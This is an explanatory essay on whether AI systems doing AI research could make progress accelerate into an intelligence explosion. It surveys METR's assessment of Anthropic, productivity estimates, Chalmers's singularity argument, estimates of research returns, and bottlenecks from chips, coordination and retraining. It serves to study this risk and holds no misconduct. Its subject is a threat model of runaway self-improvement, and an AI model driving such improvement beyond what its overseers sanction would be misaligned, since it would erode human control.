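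Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had started in an unproductive direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person chose badly. In 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Even if people chose badly half the time, a model with those two rates would win only 42 percent of the comparisons.

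Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), and AI did much worse. They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both results. Salvaggio highlights the finding that the agents did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start over. Two questions are a very small sample, but having people familiar with each question judge the answers is a more realistic test than an automatic score.

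These results may differ because the tasks were different. Anthropic's agents had a clear score to improve, while the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what evidence would settle the question.

### How much faster research goes

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial with experienced open-source programmers, METR (2025) found that tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Later models are far better, but METR has found it hard to repeat the trial. In a newer version (METR, 2026), 30 to 50 percent of the programmers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The newer trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and probably understated how much AI speeds up the work.

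Most later figures come from surveys. In a METR survey (2026), technical workers' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. At Anthropic, 130 research team members gave a median estimate of 4 times in March 2026, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that informal reports from Anthropic staff had reached about 12 times by November.

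Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code instead, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the method. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If AI made coding instantaneous and the mix of work stayed the same, the other half would still take as long as before, so their output could at most double. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. In that case, the amount of code could also at most double. At Anthropic it grew eightfold, so either researchers now use code for things they used to do in other ways, or much of the new code is of little value.

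Kwa assumed the former and used a standard formula from economics. If *M* is the growth in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend on it, their total output grows by:

*U* = *M*ᵝ = 8⁰·⁵ ≈ 2.8

The formula assumes that AI helps only with code. It also assumes that code can partly replace other work, but it gives a roughly threefold increase in total output whether that replacement is difficult or easy. If it is difficult, researchers must have become able to write about 23 times as much code per hour to explain the extra code, and they now spend only 17 percent of their time coding. If it is easy, they write only about 4 times as much code per hour but spend nearly all of their time on it.

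The estimate's weak point is the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote longer code for the same job, perhaps 1.8 times as long. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Staff may also write programs that are nice to have but contribute little to research. Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5.

Research speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. With the same chips, researchers who write eight times as much code and get 2.8 times as much done would make research go about 1.8 times as fast.

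The companies have noticed these limits. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as quickly as AI writes it. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI published no overall figure for the speed of its research, and expected that speed to rise less than its measures of activity.

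### Whether the models improve faster

The most direct evidence that AI progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

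The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests.

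Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view.

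METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but METR says it took no payment, only free use of the company's models.

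*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the public a slightly lower figure in August, when it described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

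After a year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic was about eleven months ahead of its old trend in October 2026. That is a large change for the company, but AI Impacts' standard for historical discontinuities requires a lead of at least ten years. The assessment is therefore evidence of faster progress, not of a discontinuity, and one year is too short to show whether the rate will keep rising.

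The tests are also becoming less useful as models approach the maximum score. METR could say only that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR lacked longer tasks to test it on. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

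Google DeepMind has been releasing models faster. In an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than METR's figures because it is not a measurement, and because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

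### How the three quantities fit together

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasoned in the opposite direction to Kwa, starting from faster growth in capability and working back to the researchers. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If each used to contribute half of the growth in capability, and growth then doubles while the contribution from computing power stays the same, software must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

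Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments the chips can run grows only as fast as before, researchers must get four to nine times as much done to reach the faster pace. Keeping up that pace takes still more, perhaps ten times as much by now, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because large teams have to coordinate.

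The table compares the two chains of reasoning. The last figure in the middle column extends Kwa's estimate with the assumption that software previously contributed half of the growth.

| Compared with the period before AI helped much | From code to capability (Kwa, spring 2026) | From capability to researchers (Cotra, autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | Not used |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 4 to 9 times, perhaps 10 by now |
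| Speed of software progress | 1.8 times | 2 to 3 times |
| Growth in capability | 1.4 times | 2 times |

The columns disagree most about researchers' output. Part of the gap may be real, because the models improved between spring and autumn and Kwa counted only help with code. The gap would also shrink if capability progress had sped up by less than the central estimate. METR gets a figure of 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Applying Cotra's reasoning to that figure gives software progress 1.8 times as fast and researchers who get a little over 3 times as much done, which is close to Kwa's result. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which figure is right.

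In both columns, the gain in capability growth is much smaller than the gain in researchers' productivity. That helps to explain how AI could write most of a company's code without visibly changing the company's rate of progress. If AI had made the researchers 1.5 times as productive, then under Kwa's rule and the same equal split, capability would grow only about 12 percent faster, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

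AI can also contribute a lot to progress even when the rate of progress stays steady. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research to maintain its pace, and AI systems may be doing the extra research that new staff would otherwise have had to do. Kavukcuoglu could then be right that self-improvement is a major factor in Google DeepMind's gains, even if those gains come no faster than before.

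## The argument that self-programming AI would improve ever faster

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to every machine after that. The intelligence explosion he described requires more than AI systems doing a growing share of AI research, which can happen without progress getting any faster.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this reasoning out as premises, to make clear what a sceptic has to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

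1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The conclusion could therefore be true even if machines took thirty years to get from AI+ to AI++, a pace few people would call an explosion.

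Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the argument trivially true. If better machines turn out to be too hard to design, for example, a premise is false. He admitted that the distinction is unclear for shortages of resources, so a sceptic and a believer could agree that chips will run short and still disagree about whether the argument fails.

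### Human-level AI and the step beyond it

Chalmers gave two reasons to expect AI. The brain is a biological machine, so a close enough simulation of it would behave like a person. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that no computer can do what the brain does, and the philosopher John Searle argued that even a perfect imitation might lack a mind. Chalmers replied that the machine need not be a conventional computer, and that the argument requires only intelligent behaviour, since a machine that designs better machines has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands anything.

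In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The premise looks much more plausible now, but a feedback loop in software depends on a narrower ability, doing AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the recent trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI systems will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They judge that productivity gains so far have not reached the level an intelligence explosion requires, though gains from the newest systems are probably getting close.

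Chalmers allowed for machines that are good at some things and not others. His argument works for any "self-amplifying" ability, meaning that an increase in the ability brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to create systems that have it. Programming is one of his examples. If good programs write programs that are even better at programming, programming ability explodes, and other abilities rise with it only as far as they depend on it. He thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise in this way than the ability to be happy.

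His second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods produce human-level intelligence but cannot be extended to produce anything higher. Biological reproduction is one, and copying a brain ever more accurately is another, since a perfect copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning can be extended, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers found it implausible that human intelligence happens to lie at a ceiling, as a sceptic could still argue. Computers that beat every human at chess are already evidence against such a ceiling for at least one ability.

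### The proportionality thesis

The intelligence explosion comes from the third premise. This premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows almost 14,000-fold over a hundred generations.

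Chalmers described how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then rise with every generation but never by more than about 21 percent in total. The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, because any measure that satisfies it can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that it no longer does.

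Replying to the worry about diminishing returns, Chalmers expected a 10 percent increase to produce breakthroughs, and so a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He pointed out that the difference between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also objects that the case concerns design ability, not intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability does not make the example support it, because Turing's computers could not design anything.

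Thorstad is right that the example cannot support the thesis, but the objection does not show that the thesis is false. Later researchers have tried to settle the question by measuring how much progress extra research effort produces.

### The argument restated for AI research

For AI systems that improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips, the premises become:

1. AI systems will be able to do all the work of AI research.
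2. Better software will enlarge the AI research workforce.
3. The extra effort will more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
4. Shortages of other things, such as chips for experiments and time for training, will not cancel the gain.
5. No disaster or decision will stop the process.

If all five are true, each round of improvement will come faster than the one before, until something ends the process.

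The second premise rests on an estimate of how many human researchers AI could match. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the length of a human workday. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

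The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. Forethought notes that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of human thought, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. People would probably lose this advantage, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of at least nine a year.

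Counting researchers also ignores how capable they are. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would achieve very little. This objection can also support the case for an explosion, because if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, making AI systems smarter adds more to research than running more of them.

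### When extra effort outruns difficulty

Forethought illustrates the third premise with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

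Economists write the same idea as an equation for the quality of software, *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is research effort. Doubling it multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. Doubling *A* makes further improvement harder, and divides the percentage growth that a fixed workforce can achieve by 2^β.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this gives:

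d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier growth law, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if the returns ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if *r* is exactly 1 (steady exponential growth), and falls if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, because of the larger workforce, and divides it by 2.01, because of the added difficulty. The net effect is a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They take 4.5 months for the first, an estimate of how long software improvements currently need to halve the computing power for training a model of a given ability. If the pattern continued forever, the total would be:

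4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

Li and colleagues confirm this figure. For their own limit of less than 17 months, they assume instead that software starts growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. Because the rate rises during the first doubling, that doubling takes 3.9 months.

The table compares these values with a case in which *r* is 0.7. It uses Forethought's simpler model, where λ is 1, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last.

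| Doubling | Time it takes if *r* = 1.39 | Total time | Time it takes if *r* = 0.7 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 6.1 months | 10.6 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 8.2 months | 18.7 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 months | 14.8 months | 3.7 years |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 months | 4 years | 14.6 years |
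| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 months | 106 years | 411 years |

Chan and colleagues stop after nine doublings, when progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

Even that would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard of ten years. At the old rate, nine doublings would have taken 40.5 months, so software would be about two years ahead of its trend. To get ten years ahead, it would need 31 doublings, which would make it about two billion times as efficient on the same chips. So whether a software intelligence explosion would break the trend by this standard depends on how long *r* stays above 1.

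Self-programming AI cannot improve ever faster indefinitely, because physics limits what a fixed stock of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. Training AI systems that can automate research will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for more efficient learning.

The 19-month figure also depends on more than *r*. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last, and the limit would come after about 36 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves mention that researchers duplicate each other's work, which would push λ below 1. On the other hand, full automation might speed up research immediately.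 Forethought guesses that the first doubling might then take a month or two. If it took one month, the limit would come after little more than four months.

A slowdown can also begin with a burst of progress. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as efficient in about ten months, which would put it roughly a year ahead of the old trend, and only then would the slowdown become obvious.

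Steady exponential growth would require *r* to be exactly 1, which is unlikely by chance. Forethought suggests that people might keep growth close to exponential anyway, by imposing restrictions when progress looks too fast and lifting them when it looks too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Chalmers's terms this would be a defeater, since the AI systems would still be able to improve faster.

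### How researchers estimate *r*

Nobody can yet observe AI systems doing all the research, so the estimates are based on data about human researchers. If software improves and research effort grows at steady percentage rates, the equation implies that *r* is the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a crude example from Forethought, the typical family of algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent, so *r* would be about 4. Forethought puts little weight on this result.

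Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI made more careful estimates, which Forethought reports. They counted researchers in each field and compared growth in their number with growth in efficiency. Ho and Whitfill later used the number of published papers to measure effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, who tried to account for new abilities as well as efficiency, and for the limited number of chips.

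| Estimate by | What it covers | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming, a type of optimization | 1.1 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
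| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Forethought | AI software with fixed chips | | 0.5 to 2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, only language models have a 90 percent interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. Chan and colleagues use averages across the same three fields, so their 19-month calculation is subject to the same uncertainty. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50 percent that better software alone would make progress accelerate.

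The data are also weaker than the ranges suggest. Papers about language do not include the work in computer vision that developers borrowed for language models. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate for software progress, so they assumed the rate had been constant. Most of the estimates concern how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers that can run on a chip depends on how efficiently a trained model runs.

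The most serious problem with these estimates is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big models but fairly small ones at low computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could not keep moving to larger scales, where nobody has yet found the easy improvements. The true *r* would then be lower than the historical one.

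Other gaps may make the estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding, and they treat a smarter AI system as a larger number of ordinary ones. Forethought thinks correcting each of these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Corrections of this size, in both directions, are larger than the difference between the central estimates and 1.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

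Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and resources and physical laws set limits. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain live deeper and take longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going grew eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty,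 because it comes from the problem and not the researcher.

The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find through β, and *r* can still be above 1. Under Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research increased eighteenfold, or about four doublings. The ratio gives an *r* of about 5, and Forethought reports similar values of 5 to 7 for computing hardware. These figures include spending on equipment as well as researchers, so they overstate what researchers could do by themselves. But they show that *r* can be well above 1 even when research productivity falls steeply.

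Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. The singularity he describes requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, but past data can show only that *r* was above 1 over the range they cover. He makes the same objection to Bostrom's argument that intelligence will grow quickly if a lot of design effort meets little resistance. Bostrom's examples, such as training a system on a much larger library, are plausible improvements, but they do not show that resistance would stay low. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

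Thorstad's argument about computing power is weaker. He notes that the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a finding that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather forecasting. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

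The equation also doesn't need a measure of how intelligent a computer is, but it does require that software twice as good can do twice as much research. This is true almost by definition when software improvements let the same chips run twice as many identical researchers, but it is an assumption when they make each researcher smarter. Ho and Whitfill think it plausible that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power and efficiency together, in which case an estimate of *r* based on intelligence would be lower.

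### Whether AI labour can replace chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the 19-month calculation leaves this out. Ho and Whitfill tried to include it by treating research effort at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 as a combination of staff and computing power. Each year, staff roughly doubled, computing power grew by a factor of 3.7, and software became about three times as efficient. They gave computing power a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. These figures make *r* about 0.96, even before any correction for fixed chips.

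They then asked what happens if only the labour grows. With a weight of one third on labour, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research effort by only 26 percent, because 2 to the power of one third is 1.26. This weighting divides every estimate of *r* by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and progress slows down. An explosion would need an uncorrected *r* above 3, which is near the very top of the range for language models.

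This result depends on how well labour can stand in for chips. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, enough labour can always produce more progress with the same chips. A harsher formula puts a ceiling on what labour can achieve. If *L* is labour and *K* is computing power, both starting at 1, and they have equal weight, then the pace of research is:

(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace levels off. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is ½ to the power −5, or 32 times the starting pace. At ρ = −1 it is twice the starting pace. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for ρ = −0.2, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. It also quotes Epoch AI's remark that there is no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

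If progress could speed up at most 30-fold, it could not accelerate endlessly, but a year's worth of progress would still take about 12 days. People would have little reason to care that growth was no longer super-exponential.

Experiments may also need more computing power as models grow. Chan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu as finding that, if useful experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. More efficient software does not remove the problem, because developers use the computing power it frees to train more capable models, and then need correspondingly larger experiments to test ideas for them. The conclusion does not follow if small experiments are informative enough.

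Forethought gives several reasons to think that small experiments might be enough. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI systems doing research could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear and study the data more thoroughly than people have time to. They could also concentrate on scaffolding and other work that needs few chips. None of this shows that small experiments would be enough at every scale. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving groups of researchers computing budgets of random size and measuring how much each group improves the software.

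The bottleneck would matter less if AI systems also improved and built the chips. Forethought estimates that *r* for chip design is well above 1, perhaps around 4, and adds together the *r* values of separate feedback loops. It gives a 75 percent chance that software and chip design together would make progress accelerate. That acceleration would no longer be a software intelligence explosion, and its pace would depend on factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a further loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research.

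### Whether millions of researchers can work at once

Under the equation, if ten million AI researchers started work this morning, progress would immediately speed up in proportion to ten million to the power λ. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

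*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) builds this limit into the model. Two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge, whereas a second factory making the same product still adds useful output. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work, keep the teams from repeating each other and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", such as software for managing teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology to coordinate them, limits progress.

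There are three possible results:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on *r* still decides whether progress accelerates.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

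An *r* above 1 is therefore still necessary in Trammell's model, but no longer sufficient. This weakens the argument because all the estimates of *r* come from years when the number of researchers grew far more slowly than it would after automation.

Trammell also gives reasons why AI systems might cooperate better than people. A new copy can start with all of its colleagues' knowledge, and it can read their code and results without years of training. AI systems also presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Their thinking is currently much less varied than a human team's, but it may eventually become more varied, since developers can modify a neural network much more easily than a brain. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who disagreed with him.

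These advantages could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together, up to a new, unknown limit. To find it, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The limit would be the group size at which extra agents stopped helping. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast the limit changes.

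### Retraining and other slow steps

The longest training runs now take three months or more. If every improvement required one, the doublings at the bottom of the earlier table, which take days or hours, could not happen. Li and colleagues proved that a fixed delay of any length prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date.

Forethought replies that training runs could get shorter. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to train a better system. Forethought says progress could become extremely fast if each run is somewhat shorter than the last. But growth can be singular only if the lengths of all the runs add up to a finite total, and making each run somewhat shorter does not always achieve that.

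Shorter training runs also leave less of each efficiency gain for improving the systems. In Forethought's example, only about two thirds of each doubling in efficiency goes into better systems, since 10 is roughly 30 to the power of 0.68. If training better systems is the only way to enlarge the research workforce, effort grows as *A* to the power 0.68, and the condition for acceleration becomes 0.68 × *r* > 1. With the central values of Chan and colleagues, 0.68 × *r* is 0.94, so progress would slow down even though *r* itself is well above 1. Forethought acknowledges that shortening the runs might conflict with sustaining acceleration, but does not quantify the effect.

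AI systems may not have to retrain from scratch. They could keep improving one model through post-training or build better scaffolding around it. They could also write software that runs the same model with less compute, so that more copies can work as researchers without any new training. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far such methods can go. Whether they are enough probably depends on whether the speedup is tenfold or thousandfold, since a few months' worth of improvements to an existing model is easier to imagine than years' worth.

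Training data could be another bottleneck. The supply of new internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, however, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research is largely programming and experiments, so it might avoid the shortage even if subjects such as biology, which need slow measurements of the physical world, do not. An explosion might then make AI systems much better at building AI than at anything else.

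Thorstad's version of the bottleneck objection covers every such step and amounts to Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a process stays at its old speed, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Anyone answering the objection therefore has to argue that AI systems will keep removing bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how AI systems could do this, if automation spreads quickly enough in both software and hardware. There is no good evidence yet on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

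### What AI researchers think

According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of Good's feedback loop. Others compare it to earlier tools such as spreadsheets, which made people more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, from AI systems that help with programming to ones that do research on their own.

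They agreed much less about what would happen next. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The companies' researchers may know more, because they use unreleased models and see how much those models help. But they also have a stronger motive to believe in the technology they are building, and the interviews do not show how much each of these explains the difference.

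The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. The interviewers defined automated AI research broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, which is far short of doing all the work. They defined an intelligence explosion as each generation arriving faster than the last, but described the result as exponential growth. Participants could have accepted this definition whether they expected doubling times to stay constant or get shorter.

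Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. They wanted a variety of views and did not claim that their sample was representative. The interviews took place before AI systems proved famous theorems and wrote most of the code at leading companies, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

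## Whether faster AI progress would spread to the rest of technology

If AI software became a thousand times as efficient by 2030 on the same chips, that would break the trend of AI progress, but medicines, batteries and power stations might keep improving at their old rates. The break would spread to technology as a whole only if AI systems were good at research in other fields, more thinking sped up that research, and people built and used the results.

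Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, separate the two kinds of break with a pair of equations, in which *C* is ability at cognitive tasks and *P* is productivity at physical ones:

d*C*/d*t* = *C*^(1+ω)

d*P*/d*t* = *C*^γ × *F*

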